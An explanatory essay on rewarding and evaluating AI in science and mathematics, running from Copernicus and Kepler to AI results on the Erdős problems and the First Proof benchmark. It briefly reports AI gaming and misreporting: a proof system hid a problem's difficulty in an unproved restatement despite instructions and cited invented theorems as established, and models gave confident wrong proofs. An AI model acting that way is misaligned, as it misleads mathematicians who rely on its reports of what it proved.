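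Copernicus also needed fewer motions than Ptolemy, leaving aside the Moon and the small corrections. Ptolemy needed 11, two for each of the five planets and one for the Sun. Six of these took exactly one year, measured against the stars. Copernicus replaced those six with a single motion, Earth's, so he needed six in total.

According to the Tufts notes, the common scale let astronomers work out the planets' distances from the Sun by triangulation. Kepler's third law relates those distances to the planets' periods, so Kepler could hardly have found it within Ptolemy's system. Nobody could have learned how useful the scale would be from the size of the errors in 1543.

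### Kepler's tables, 84 years later

In 1627 Kepler published the *Rudolphine Tables*, which finally gave the Sun-centred system a large lead in accuracy. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography calls Kepler's system nearly 100 times more accurate than its predecessors. But the same work's article *Kepler, Johannes* says that the tables kept Mars within 10 arcminutes of its true position, when earlier predictions had been wrong by up to 5 degrees. That is a 30-fold improvement, the same figure given in the University of Cambridge's *Tycho Brahe and Astronomical Tables*. Gingerich puts the largest error for Mars at only 2 arcminutes once Earth had an elliptical orbit too. The factor of 30 seems safer for the published tables, because Kepler relied on Brahe's estimate of the Sun's distance, which was much too small. Tufts University notes on the tables attribute discrepancies of a few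 arcminutes to that estimate.

Astronomers did not need ellipses to match Brahe's observations. In *Epicycles, eccentrics, and ellipses*, Gearhart (1985) concluded that adding one or two epicycles to models built from circles would have been enough, and that astronomers of the time had the mathematics to do it. David Fabricius, one of Kepler's correspondents, said he could fit the observations equally well with circles. Kepler rejected the model because it had no physical cause behind it.

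### The missing parallax

Aristarchus of Samos had proposed a Sun-centred system in the third century BC. Patel recalled the obvious objection that if Earth goes round the Sun, the stars should appear to change their relative positions during the year. Nobody could see this effect, which is called parallax. The theory could be right only if the stars were too far away for the shift to be visible. They were, but at the time this explanation must have looked like an excuse.

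If a star is d times as far away as the Sun, its direction changes by 2/d radians between opposite sides of Earth's orbit. Brahe could measure angles to about 2 arcminutes, or 0.00058 radians. If Earth moved and he still saw no shift, the stars had to be at least 3,400 times as far away as the Sun, or about 360 times as far away as Saturn. The nearest star is about 270,000 times as far away as the Sun and shifts by 1.5 arcseconds, about 1/80 of the smallest shift Brahe could detect. Friedrich Bessel published the first reliable measurement of a star's parallax in 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus's book.

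Brahe also tried to test the two systems by measuring how close Mars comes to Earth. In Ptolemy's system Mars is never nearer than the Sun, while in Copernicus's it comes to about half the Sun's distance. Earth's rotation moves an observer a long way between evening and morning, so a nearby planet should shift slightly against the stars overnight. Gingerich reports that in 1585 Brahe got a negative value for this shift, or parallax, which no distance could produce. Brahe suspected that the atmosphere was bending the light and drew up tables to correct for it.

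In 1587 one of these tables gave Brahe the Copernican answer, and he wrote to several people to announce it. Then he discovered that the table was wrong and stopped mentioning the result. The Copernican prediction was true, but the shift he was looking for was far too small to see with the naked eye, because the Sun is 20 times as far away as astronomers of his day thought.

### Removing an assumption

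Brahe never accepted that Earth moves. He considered it a "lazy, sluggish body" unfit for motion, and proposed that the Sun circles Earth while the other planets circle the Sun. His system and Copernicus's give the same directions for the planets, so more precise observations of the planets could not have shown which was right.

Tao told Patel that progress often requires deleting an assumption rather than adding a theory. Aristotle taught that objects naturally come to rest, so people wondered why they themselves didn't fall over if Earth was moving. Newton resolved this difficulty by accepting that a moving body keeps moving unless something acts on it. Kepler, before him, still thought the Sun had to keep pushing the planets along. Darwin removed a similar assumption, that species do not change.

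Removing one difficulty can expose others. Leibniz criticised Newton's theory because it had gravity acting across empty space without any mechanism. Newton also could not explain why the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity pulls on. Both puzzles lasted until Einstein. Someone ranking theories in 1687 by how few questions they left open might have placed Newton's rather low.

### Rewarding an AI system for fruitfulness

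An AI system that searched for theories and was rewarded only for fitting existing observations would discard Copernicus's theory if Tao's version of the history were right. With the actual figures, the result would depend on the test, because Copernicus's theory predicts Mars's longitude more accurately and Ptolemy's predicts the Sun's more accurately. Gearhart's result suggests that if the system could also add circles, it could keep reducing the errors without ever having a reason to put the Sun in the centre.

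Aristarchus is a better example for Tao's argument. No predictive tables of his survive, and stellar parallax, the most obvious consequence of his theory, seemed not to occur. A system rewarded only for present accuracy would have discarded his theory.

Patel asked how anyone could recognise a theory that makes a lot of later work possible. He imagined Bell Labs in the 1940s, where engineers were writing many papers on sending signals down wires, and one paper introduced the bit. He wanted to know how a reviewer would see that this idea also mattered for probability and computer science. Tao answered that "a lot of it's the test of time", since an idea's value depends partly on whether other people adopt it.

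Fruitfulness is therefore hard to use as a training reward. Copernicus's theory took 84 years to produce much better tables, and by then Brahe's observations and Kepler's mathematics had also contributed, so it is unclear how much of the reward should go to Copernicus. There are also few examples to learn from. Tao said we have one timeline of history and perhaps a hundred stories of turning points, whereas a million alien civilisations might give us enough data.

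Patel also compared Newton's *Principia* (1687) with Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). Darwin's idea seems simpler, and the biologist Thomas Huxley scolded himself for not having thought of it. So why did it come almost two centuries later? Patel suggested that Newton's theory was easier to check. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so if gravity weakens with the square of the distance, it should be 3,600 times weaker there than at the ground:

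9.8 / 3,600 = 0.0027 metres per second squared

The Moon's distance and its period of 27.3 days also give an acceleration of 0.0027 m/s². Darwin had no comparable calculation. His evidence was overwhelming, but it was cumulative and mostly about the past. The Roman poet Lucretius had a similar idea in the first century BC but could not run an experiment that would make people take it seriously. Patel wondered whether AI will likewise progress fastest where ideas are easy to test, even if they are harder to think of.

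Tao replied that scientists also have to persuade each other. Darwin wrote in plain English, without equations, and connected many scattered facts. He did not know how heredity worked, but he convinced people that later scientists would fill such gaps. Newton wrote in Latin and held back some of his best insights from rivals. His work spread only after others had explained it more simply. Tao could not see how to reward an AI system for being persuasive in this way, and thought it might be a good thing that AI is "not yet optimized to be persuasive".

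Patel asked why nobody put Darwin's theory together earlier. Persuasion explains that less well than it explains why the theory spread. But Tao is right that presentation affects what scientists use. Kepler's tables were hard to use, partly because finding a planet's position at a given time meant solving an equation by repeated approximation. Gingerich (2005), in *Credentialing Kepler*, notes that other astronomers had published easier versions by the middle of the century.

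### What can be scored anyway

Some signs of a good theory are easier to measure, and the clearest is successfully predicting something nobody has yet observed. In 1629 Kepler announced that Mercury would pass in front of the Sun in November 1631. He died in 1630, but Pierre Gassendi saw it from Paris. Kepler's prediction was off by 10 arcminutes, while tables based on Ptolemy or Copernicus were off by 5 degrees. Jeremiah Horrocks saw Venus cross the Sun in 1639. Athreya and Gingerich, in *An Analysis of Kepler's Rudolphine Tables*, argue that these successes gave astronomers a powerful reason to adopt the ellipse and the area law.

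An automated system could have scored either prediction without knowing what later scientists would think. But it would have been scoring Kepler's finished theory, 88 years after Copernicus published his. Copernicus's own version made new predictions about the stars and the distance of Mars, but the instruments of his time could not test them.

Simplicity can be scored immediately. Statisticians often compare models with the Bayesian information criterion,

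k ln n − 2 ln L

where k is the number of adjustable values in the model, n is the number of observations, and L is the probability the fitted model gives to those observations. The model with the lower score wins. With 100 observations, each extra adjustable value adds 4.6 to the score, so another epicycle has to improve the fit enough to pay for itself. But somebody still has to decide what to count. Ptolemy wins by 15 circles to 18, while Copernicus wins by 6 motions to 11, and the second count measures unification better because it rewards him for tracing six yearly motions to one cause.

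Tao partly answered his own doubts by suggesting that fruitful ideas may leave traces in data, such as citations or mentions at conferences. He recalled a study that estimated how often scientists read the papers they cite by tracking misprints copied from one reference list to the next. Similar methods might show which results other researchers actually use, but only after they have used them, and might favor fashionable work.

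A research system also does not have to settle on one theory. Brahe consulted both sets of tables for nearly forty years. An AI system could similarly keep working on a theory that predicts no better than its rival but explains more with fewer assumptions. This would keep the system from discarding some unfinished ideas too early, though each one would take effort that could go into testing something else.

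### Gauss's primes and a language for plausibility

Mathematicians face the same problem with conjectures. A proof assistant such as Lean can check a finished proof, but AI systems have no comparable way to judge whether an unproved statement is plausible or a strategy is promising. Tao said we still rely on experts and the test of time for those judgments. He would like a semi-formal language for the way scientists argue from data and partial explanations, and he gave arguments about the prime numbers as an example of what it would have to capture.

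Gauss estimated the number of primes up to x as x/ln x. For primes up to a million, this gives 72,382, and the true count, 78,498, is 8% higher. Up to a billion, the true count is 5% higher. In 1896, Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin independently proved that the percentage error approaches zero as x grows, a result now called the prime number theorem.

Tao said the formula was revolutionary because it described the primes statistically. It led mathematicians to treat the primes as if they were random, with a number near x having about a 1/ln x chance of being prime. If x and x + 2 were independent, the chance that both are prime would be about 1/(ln x)². These chances add up to infinity over all numbers, so the model predicts infinitely many twin primes.

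Taken literally, though, the model also predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by one, which is false because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Mathematicians therefore correct the model for divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and so on. For twin primes, the correction multiplies the estimate by about 1.32. The corrected model predicts 8,248 pairs up to a million, and the actual count is 8,169. This kind of agreement convinces mathematicians that the twin prime conjecture is true. Tao told Patel that mathematicians believe the Riemann hypothesis for similar reasons, and that if it were false, the primes would have a secret pattern that the model doesn't include.

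Probability theory can formalise part of this reasoning. Under Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of a conjecture after some evidence equal the earlier odds multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is if the conjecture is true than if it is false. Suppose the evidence is 20 times more likely if the conjecture is true. Someone who started at even odds should then be 95% confident, while someone who started at 1 to 100 should be 17% confident. The rule cannot determine whose starting odds were better, and Tao mentioned this subjectivity as a limitation.

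Numerical evidence can also mislead. Gauss had a second, more accurate formula, which adds up 1/ln t over all values of t up to x. Beyond the first few numbers, it has been slightly too high in every case anyone has calculated. In 1914 John Littlewood proved that it is too low infinitely often, but the first such case is probably a number with more than 300 digits. A system that learned from the calculated cases would therefore predict with near certainty that the formula is always too high.

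A plausibility score would therefore need to reflect why a pattern should hold as well as how many examples fit it. Tao added that the score must be hard to cheat, because reinforcement learning is very good at finding loopholes. He suggested starting with simple AI systems that invent their own strategies for problems in basic arithmetic. Researchers could run many of these small simulations of how mathematics develops and see which early signs of a good idea were reliable.

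## The Erdős problems: many cheap attempts, few correct answers

People can count how often AI solves precisely stated problems because these have definite answers, whereas it can take decades to find out whether a theory or a strategy was a good idea. In 2026 much of that counting used the problems of Paul Erdős (1913–1996), a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions in papers and letters. He offered prizes for many of them, from $10 to thousands of dollars.

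For a long time nobody had a convenient list of the Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began one in early 2023, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). He wanted it mainly for himself, and put it on a website so he could reach it from anywhere. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) gives the total on 31 October 2025 as 1,105 problems, 685 of them open. By August 2026 there were 1,217, with 652 open.

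The list suited AI companies because it put hundreds of short, mostly precise questions in one place. Most are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done better than in other fields. They range from problems that are almost exercises to famous conjectures, so even a fairly weak system has a chance of solving something. In August 2025 Bloom also added a comment section, which drew people willing to discuss proofs, including Tao.

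Some of the problems listed as open had already been solved. In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that the site still listed as open. On Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a solution to problem 333, which he and his friend Liam Price believed was the first Erdős problem solved by an AI working alone. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. The pair succeeded with problem 728 in early January. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes that problem as open but minor, and within reach of known methods.

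### Jumping machines

In March Tao told Patel that AI had helped solve about 50 of the problems and that about 600 remained unsolved. Almost all of the 50 had "basically no literature". Erdős had mentioned each one once or twice, and perhaps a few people had tried it casually without writing anything up. The typical solution combined an obscure technique with another published result.

For about a month, AI solved Erdős problems outright in one go, but then this stopped. Tao knew of three attempts to run leading models on every problem in the list, which produced minor observations and some forgotten solutions but nothing new.

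Tao compared the problems to a mountain range in the dark, with walls three feet, six feet, fifteen feet and a mile high, where nobody knows which walls are which. He likened AI tools to machines that can jump two metres, higher than any person. They sometimes jump in the wrong direction or crash, but if enough of them try, they find the low walls that people had missed. They could not jump a little way, hold on, pull others up and jump again from there. Human mathematicians make progress in these smaller steps, by working out which parts of a problem they can solve first.

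Patel saw a reason for optimism. Once an AI system can work at a given level of difficulty, its owner can try it on every problem at that level at once, whereas nobody can make a million copies of Tao. Tao agreed that AI excels at breadth and human experts at depth. Mathematicians concentrate on a few deep problems because that is what people are good at. He thought they should also create very broad classes of problems, let AI make the easy observations, and then work on the "islands of difficulty" that remain.

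Tao also warned that the successes gave a misleading impression. He said that in systematic studies an AI tool solved any given problem perhaps 1% or 2% of the time, and that "you just pick the winners". At 1.5%, a sweep through 600 open problems would solve about nine. Someone who read only the nine announcements would not know that the system had failed on the other 591. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator" in *FrontierMath Erdős*.

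### From 700 problems to five new answers

One team did report how many problems it tried. From 2 to 9 December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on the company's Gemini model, on the 700 problems then marked open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened to the answers and says that the team emphasised these figures on Tao's advice.

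Aletheia writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical English and has a built-in verifier, also a language model, to reject bad ones. The verifier let through 212 answers. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists, quickly screened these, and experts then examined the 27 most promising. Twelve answers were too ambiguous to grade.

| Stage | Number | Share of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 | 100% |
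| Answers that passed the AI verifier | 212 | 30% |
| Answers that people could grade | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Correct and on the intended problem | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new | 5 | 0.7% |

Of the 63 correct answers, 50 solved a problem Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. Usually Aletheia had used the wrong meaning of a technical term because nobody had given it the conventions of Bloom's site. In a few cases the site's copy of the problem contained an error, or Erdős had stated the problem badly himself.

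The 13 that remained are the usual source for a success rate of about 2%, but the literature already contained solutions to eight of them, as *From Solvers to Research* (2026) also notes. Aletheia found the published solution to five of those eight. It produced its own proofs for the other three, and people later discovered older ones. So it proved eight results itself (1.1% of 700), of which five seemed new (0.7%), and only two of those five settled a whole problem (0.3%). Later accounts count four new solutions rather than five. Tao's 1% to 2% is therefore about right for correct answers but too high for new ones.

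Feng and colleagues found that the longest and hardest step was working out whether a solution already existed and whether it addressed the intended question. Their count of new solutions had once stood at nine. Problem 1089, for example, had been answered in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have noticed that they had solved an Erdős problem. Evaluation, in the sense used earlier, therefore took longer than checking the proofs, and a proof assistant would not have helped with it.

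The new results were also modest. The team's experts judged that none of the five would make a research paper by itself, and some were at the level of exercises for graduate students. The best, on problem 1051, gives a condition under which a certain infinite sum must be irrational, and it grew into a paper after people and AI generalised it together. The right expert could easily have solved any of the five, but no expert had spent the time, which is close to what Tao meant by breadth.

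### What a correct proof costs

A low success rate makes checking expensive even when attempts cost almost nothing. Suppose that 1% of attempts succeed, that each attempt costs $1 in computing, and that an expert charges $100 to check it. One correct proof then takes 100 attempts on average, which cost $100 to generate and $10,000 to check. Making the attempts free would cut the total by about 1%.

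A cheap filter saves much more. Suppose an AI filter passes 90% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones. If 10 of 1,000 attempts are correct, it passes 9 of those and about 49 of the 990 wrong ones, so the experts read about 58 proofs instead of 1,000. Each correct proof now costs them about $650 to find, not counting the cost of running the filter.

Most of what they read is still wrong, because the model produced 99 wrong proofs for every correct one. By Bayes' rule, passing the filter multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by 18 (90% divided by 5%). The odds rise from 1:99 to 18:99, so about 15% of the survivors are correct. If the model improved until 10% of its attempts were correct, about 67% of the survivors would be correct with the same filter. A better model therefore leaves fewer wrong proofs to read for each correct one.

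Running a second filter of the same quality would leave 8 correct proofs and 2 or 3 wrong ones, provided the two filters made unrelated mistakes. Two language models with similar training would probably make related ones. Price and Barreto used a version of this method, feeding ChatGPT's proofs back to it until it found no more errors. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reports that such checks can be useful but miss many errors and flag some that aren't there.

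Among the 200 answers that Aletheia's verifier accepted and people could grade, 31.5% were technically correct, a higher share than in the invented example, but only 6.5% correctly answered the intended question. The team did not have enough experts to grade the 488 answers the verifier rejected, so nobody knows how many good proofs were among them.

### Letting Lean do the checking

Google DeepMind's second sweep replaced the fallible filter with a strict one, the proof checker Lean. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes the system, AlphaProof Nexus, which writes its proofs in Lean. It starts from a formal statement with a placeholder where the proof should go. A language model replaces the placeholder with a rough plan, which usually has gaps of its own, and Lean identifies the steps that fail. The model revises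 the plan and Lean checks it again until no gaps remain or the budget runs out. The full version also ranks its unfinished plans and builds on the better ones.

The team ran it on all 353 formal statements of Erdős problems then available, and it proved 9 of them, or 2.5%. People had no wrong proofs to read and only had to confirm that each of the 9 statements matched the problem Erdős had posed, since a mismatch is a separate source of error.

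However, Adamczewski and Bloom point out that some of the 353 statements counted as problems are parts or variants of the same problem. The nine solved statements belong to seven problems, and the system clearly resolved four of those (26, 125, 152 and 846). It settled only two of the three parts of problem 12, for example, so that problem remains open.

In its failed attempts, the system made two kinds of error that Lean blocked but a tired referee might miss in a long written proof. It often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved helper statement that repeated the original in slightly different words, even after the researchers told it not to. It also relied on theorems that it had made up but described as established results.

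Formal plans are also useful because they show exactly which steps are missing. According to The Decoder, mathematicians who worked with the system told its developers that even failed attempts had helped them understand a problem. This is a start toward the handholds that Tao had said the jumping machines lacked.

Lean also changed where the money went. The researchers put the computing cost at a few hundred dollars per problem. If that means $300 for every statement they tried, the whole sweep cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each statement proved. Checking cost almost nothing, which is the reverse of the invented example. Tao's near-zero cost applies to untested ideas. The cost of a proof that passes a strict test includes all the attempts that failed, whether the money goes to computing or to experts' time.

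### Luck or height?

A success rate of 1% could mean that each attempt has a 1% chance of solving any given problem, in which case 100 attempts at each would solve most of them. Or it could mean that current AI can solve only 1% of the problems, in which case more attempts at the rest would be wasted. Tao's image of walls suggests the second, and by the autumn there was some evidence for it.

Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, and Bloom picked 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose them for interest and difficulty, and included only those for which a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five AI models each got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

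They then ran Astra again, with varying budgets. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four. It solved problem 1 in two attempts out of four, and problems 548 and 571 in one out of three each. A further 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures all failed.

In total, 14 of the 192 attempts succeeded, or about 7%. If every attempt had had a 7% chance, Astra would almost never have succeeded in all ten attempts at two particular problems. So success depended far more on the problem than on luck. Two problems were well within reach, three were near the limit, and the others were out of reach, at least for that model at those budgets.

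Astra's benchmark run cost roughly $20,000 and solved two problems, or about $10,000 each. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 and solved five, or about $44,000 each. Adamczewski and Bloom reasonably call $10,000 modest for an important open problem. But the later solutions cost more than the first ones, and most problems on the list remained unsolved no matter how much they spent.

### Problem 1196 and the backlog

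The pause that Tao described to Patel was already ending in April, when Price, who has no formal training in advanced mathematics, got ChatGPT to solve problem 1196. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Adding up 1/(a ln a) for every member a of this set gives about 0.91. Erdős proved in 1935 that this sum stays below a fixed limit for every primitive set. Problem 1196 asks whether the sum can be more than slightly above 1 when the set contains only large numbers, and ChatGPT proved that it cannot.

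The method surprised specialists. People who had worked on the problem had begun by translating it into the language of probability, but ChatGPT did not. Tao told Castelvecchi that its proof still implicitly established a link between whole numbers and probability. A reader could have confirmed that every step was correct without noticing this link, the most interesting thing about the proof.

Lean could confirm the steps but not reveal the link. Barreto had the proof formalized automatically with software from the start-up Math, Inc., which was unusual at the time. A paper containing the proof appeared in May, co-authored by Price, Barreto, Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University and other mathematicians. Another AI system, described in *LeanMarathon* (2026), later formalized the proof from that paper as 44 lemmas and theorems.

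In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) complains more generally that AI-written proofs have nearly flawless spelling and grammar but often give too much detail on trivial steps and too little on the new ones, or even obscure them. Readers have to find the important part themselves, which makes even a correct proof slow to assess.

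Few submissions got as much expert attention as Price's. The community keeps a public record of AI contributions to the Erdős problems, with a category for claimed solutions that nobody has assessed. That category had usually held one or two entries at most, but in a Mastodon thread that spring, Tao wrote that it now held nearly twenty, an "unprecedented backlog". He dated the rise from the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the publicity around problem 1196.

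Some of these twenty entries were very long. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people were posting papers of 100 to 200 pages in which AI had generated, checked and written up the proof. "But no human has read it, and no human is going to read it," he said. By August, according to Tao, the site had dozens of AI-generated submissions. Many were probably correct, but for a substantial number, no expert had volunteered to vouch for them, and in several cases the submitters said they were not qualified to do so themselves.

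Price acknowledges that he cannot verify his own results, and he relies on Barreto to help find mathematicians who can. Not everyone has such help, and the supply of experts was, if anything, shrinking. Tao had stepped back from the site to do other work. Noga Alon of Princeton University, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, had stopped trying to solve more because he saw no point once AI had started on them.

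### The unit distance problem

On 20 May OpenAI announced a much more significant result, on Problem 90. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 points with a spacing of 1 has 180 such pairs. In a large grid the number is close to 2n, because nearly every point has four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair involves two points.

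A finer grid does better. If the spacing is 1/5, two points are one unit apart when they differ by 5 steps along one direction, or by 3 steps along one and 4 along the other (since 3² + 4² = 5²). Each point away from the edge now has 12 neighbours at distance 1, which gives close to 6n pairs. Other spacings raise the multiple further, without limit but extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. More precisely, for any fixed ε above zero, however small, the number of pairs would eventually stay below

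n^(1 + ε)

Mathematicians generally believed Erdős, but OpenAI's model found a counterexample, a family of arrangements that beats this bound for some fixed ε. The model used algebraic number theory, a field far from the geometry of points in a plane, in a way nobody had managed for this problem.

Nine leading mathematicians examined the proof in a companion paper and gave a simpler version. One of them, the Fields medallist Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the proof without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Within weeks, people had substantially improved the result, and Bloom and three others had used related techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture, on sums and products of real numbers.

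The discovery was still, in one sense, a success selected from attempts at many problems. OpenAI says that the model was a general-purpose one, not aimed at this problem in particular, and that it solved the problem while being evaluated on a collection of Erdős problems.

### Tao's March figures by the end of 2026

On 1 August OpenAI published ten results, all with Lean proofs, from its then-unreleased model Astra. They included solutions to three more Erdős problems, 146, 180 and 183. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success, though it had not spent much on each.

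In October OpenAI released far more. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems from across mathematics and that the papers fell into 372 groups of results, a rate of about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) adds that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372, a rate of about 6%.

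Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems on Bloom's list had been solved by 29 October, many through OpenAI's release. It also reports Bloom's rough estimate that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before August.

The March plateau lasted only weeks. Tao had half expected it to end, since he had told Patel that the next big advance in the models might breach "a few more" walls. Such an advance did end the plateau, but he greatly underestimated how many walls it would breach.

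His remark that AI solved problems with almost no literature fairly described the first 50 it solved, but it no longer holds. Problems 90, 146 and 183 were famous in their fields and the subject of many papers, and Adamczewski and Bloom call the solution of these three a watershed. Their view carries some weight because Bloom had earlier criticised using his own list to measure AI's progress.

The 1% to 2% figure is also out of date, though the newer rates are hard to compare with it because OpenAI chose its own 4,000 problems and Bloom chose his 68 to be hard. Most attempts on both lists still fail. Some selection bias remains, but less than in the spring, because OpenAI has given a total for its October run and Epoch AI reports every attempt in its benchmark.

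Tao's contrast between breadth and depth is harder to judge. The unit distance proof is deep by any ordinary standard, but we might also expect a broad system to find it, because few people know both discrete geometry and algebraic number theory well enough to try combining them. Tao may have underrated how often a hard problem can be solved with a tool from another field. His description of machines as either solving a problem or making no progress also needs changing, since another 27% of OpenAI's October results settle special cases of a problem.

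The price per result has fallen at the same time. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the computing for each October result cost $100 to $1,000. But only 42% of the 372 sets of results came with a complete Lean proof, which left more than 200 for people to check by reading, about ten times the backlog that had alarmed Tao in the spring. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, and OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen.

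## First Proof: AI answers to unpublished research problems, graded by experts

First Proof, the project behind Tao's remark in March about a verification bottleneck, has tested what it takes to check AI proofs by reading them. Experts read every answer the AI systems submitted in its second and third rounds, so we can roughly compare the resources needed to produce a proof with those needed to check it.

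### Questions with hidden answers

Eleven mathematicians began the project on 5 February 2026 by posting ten questions that had come up in their own research (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). They had answered each one in about five pages or less and had not put the answers online. Most of the questions were lemmas, minor theorems that help to prove a larger one. The team posted encrypted answers with the questions and unlocked them about a week later.

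In his congress essay, Tao notes that when AI solves a famous open problem, outsiders often don't know how many other problems it failed on, how much computing it used, how much help people gave, or how much of the solution was already in the literature. A benchmark of open problems with a fixed budget can reveal the first three, but Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that it doesn't reveal how much was already in the literature, a problem known as contamination. First Proof addresses contamination by using problems whose proofs are unpublished, so a model cannot have memorised them.

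From the second batch on, contributors recorded in advance what was new in their proof and how difficult they thought the problem was. Without such a record, experts can easily decide afterwards that any problem an AI solved must have been easy.

Even so, there was some contamination. Howlett (2026) reported in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that a proof nearly identical to the one for the ninth question already existed. A proof sketch for the first question was in an archived copy of its author's website, but the models could not fill in the gaps.

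### The February trial

Anyone could submit answers to the first batch of problems, but nobody was assigned to grade them. The organisers tried the best public models themselves and got confident proofs of all ten statements, two of which were correct. Amateurs and professionals who set up groups of models to check each other's work added only one more correct proof.

OpenAI and Google did better with systems the public could not use. OpenAI posted ten answers from an unreleased model, which had received "expert feedback" from mathematicians, and thought six were probably right. Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, reported that five still appeared to be correct by mid-March. Google's Aletheia, the agent from the Erdős sweep, appeared to have six correct answers, although experts disagreed about one. Howlett wrote that together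 the two systems had solved up to eight problems, at least in part. Moskowitz, in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, later put the total at at least six.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Howlett that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". They would cite a real result but overstate it, or make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said that nobody who understood the vocabulary would make some of these errors. Referees therefore couldn't take fluent technical language as a sign that the author knew the subject.

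Tao later called the response "chaotic" because it produced many more plausible solutions than experts or automated tools could readily check or absorb. He saw the same trouble in the backlog at the Erdős problems site.

### The second batch

For the next round, the organisers set up a foundation, raised money and ran the tests themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The organisers accepted only systems built on models that the public could use by 28 May, which excluded Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). Each system received ten problems, whose human proofs were up to eight pages long, and had 24 hours to answer them without further prompting.

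One entry was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and have the same model or others criticise and repair its work. Tao was a principal investigator on UCLA's harness. Liam Price, who had prompted the solution to Erdős problem 1196, worked on ProofCouncil, the harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University.

Thirty mathematicians met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June to grade the answers. They saw animal names such as Ocelot and Badger instead of the systems' names. Two or three specialists reviewed each answer, and the editors then gave it one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two were passes. A mathematical flaw counted as minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without further review. Referees could not fail a correct, comprehensible proof for bad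 writing or missing citations.

| System | Flawless | Minor | Major | Rejected | Computing cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 | $531 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 | $23 |
| Princeton Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

Of the 39 answers, 17 passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing answer. ProofCouncil produced no answer to problem 6 because of server errors at OpenAI, though the organisers thought it would plausibly have solved the problem otherwise. Timeouts or similar faults also appear to have corrupted at least four of Momus's calls to the model.

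The most impressive answer was ProofCouncil's to problem 5, which asked whether a heat equation with random noise and a very irregular force could have more than one long-run statistical equilibrium. ProofCouncil proved that it could not, using a different method from the contributors', and all three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. The contributors had needed four to five weeks to solve the problem, and ProofCouncil's computing cost $313.

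Problem 3 is easier to state. Suppose several people own shares in a company and each votes yes, independently, with probability p. Is there always at least a probability p that the yes voters hold a fraction p or more of the shares, however the shares are divided? For p = 0.4 the answer is no. With three equal owners, at least two must vote yes, and the probability of that is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

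The problem asks which values of p always work. The contributors had proved that all values up to 10⁻⁴⁶ do, by connecting the question to a conjecture almost 40 years old. ProofCouncil missed this connection, but it proved that 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on always work, as do 2/7, 2/9 and the rest of a family that appears to be new. Neither answer is complete, so the three referees had to judge how much credit a partial answer deserved, and all of them recommended minor revisions.

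### How the answers failed

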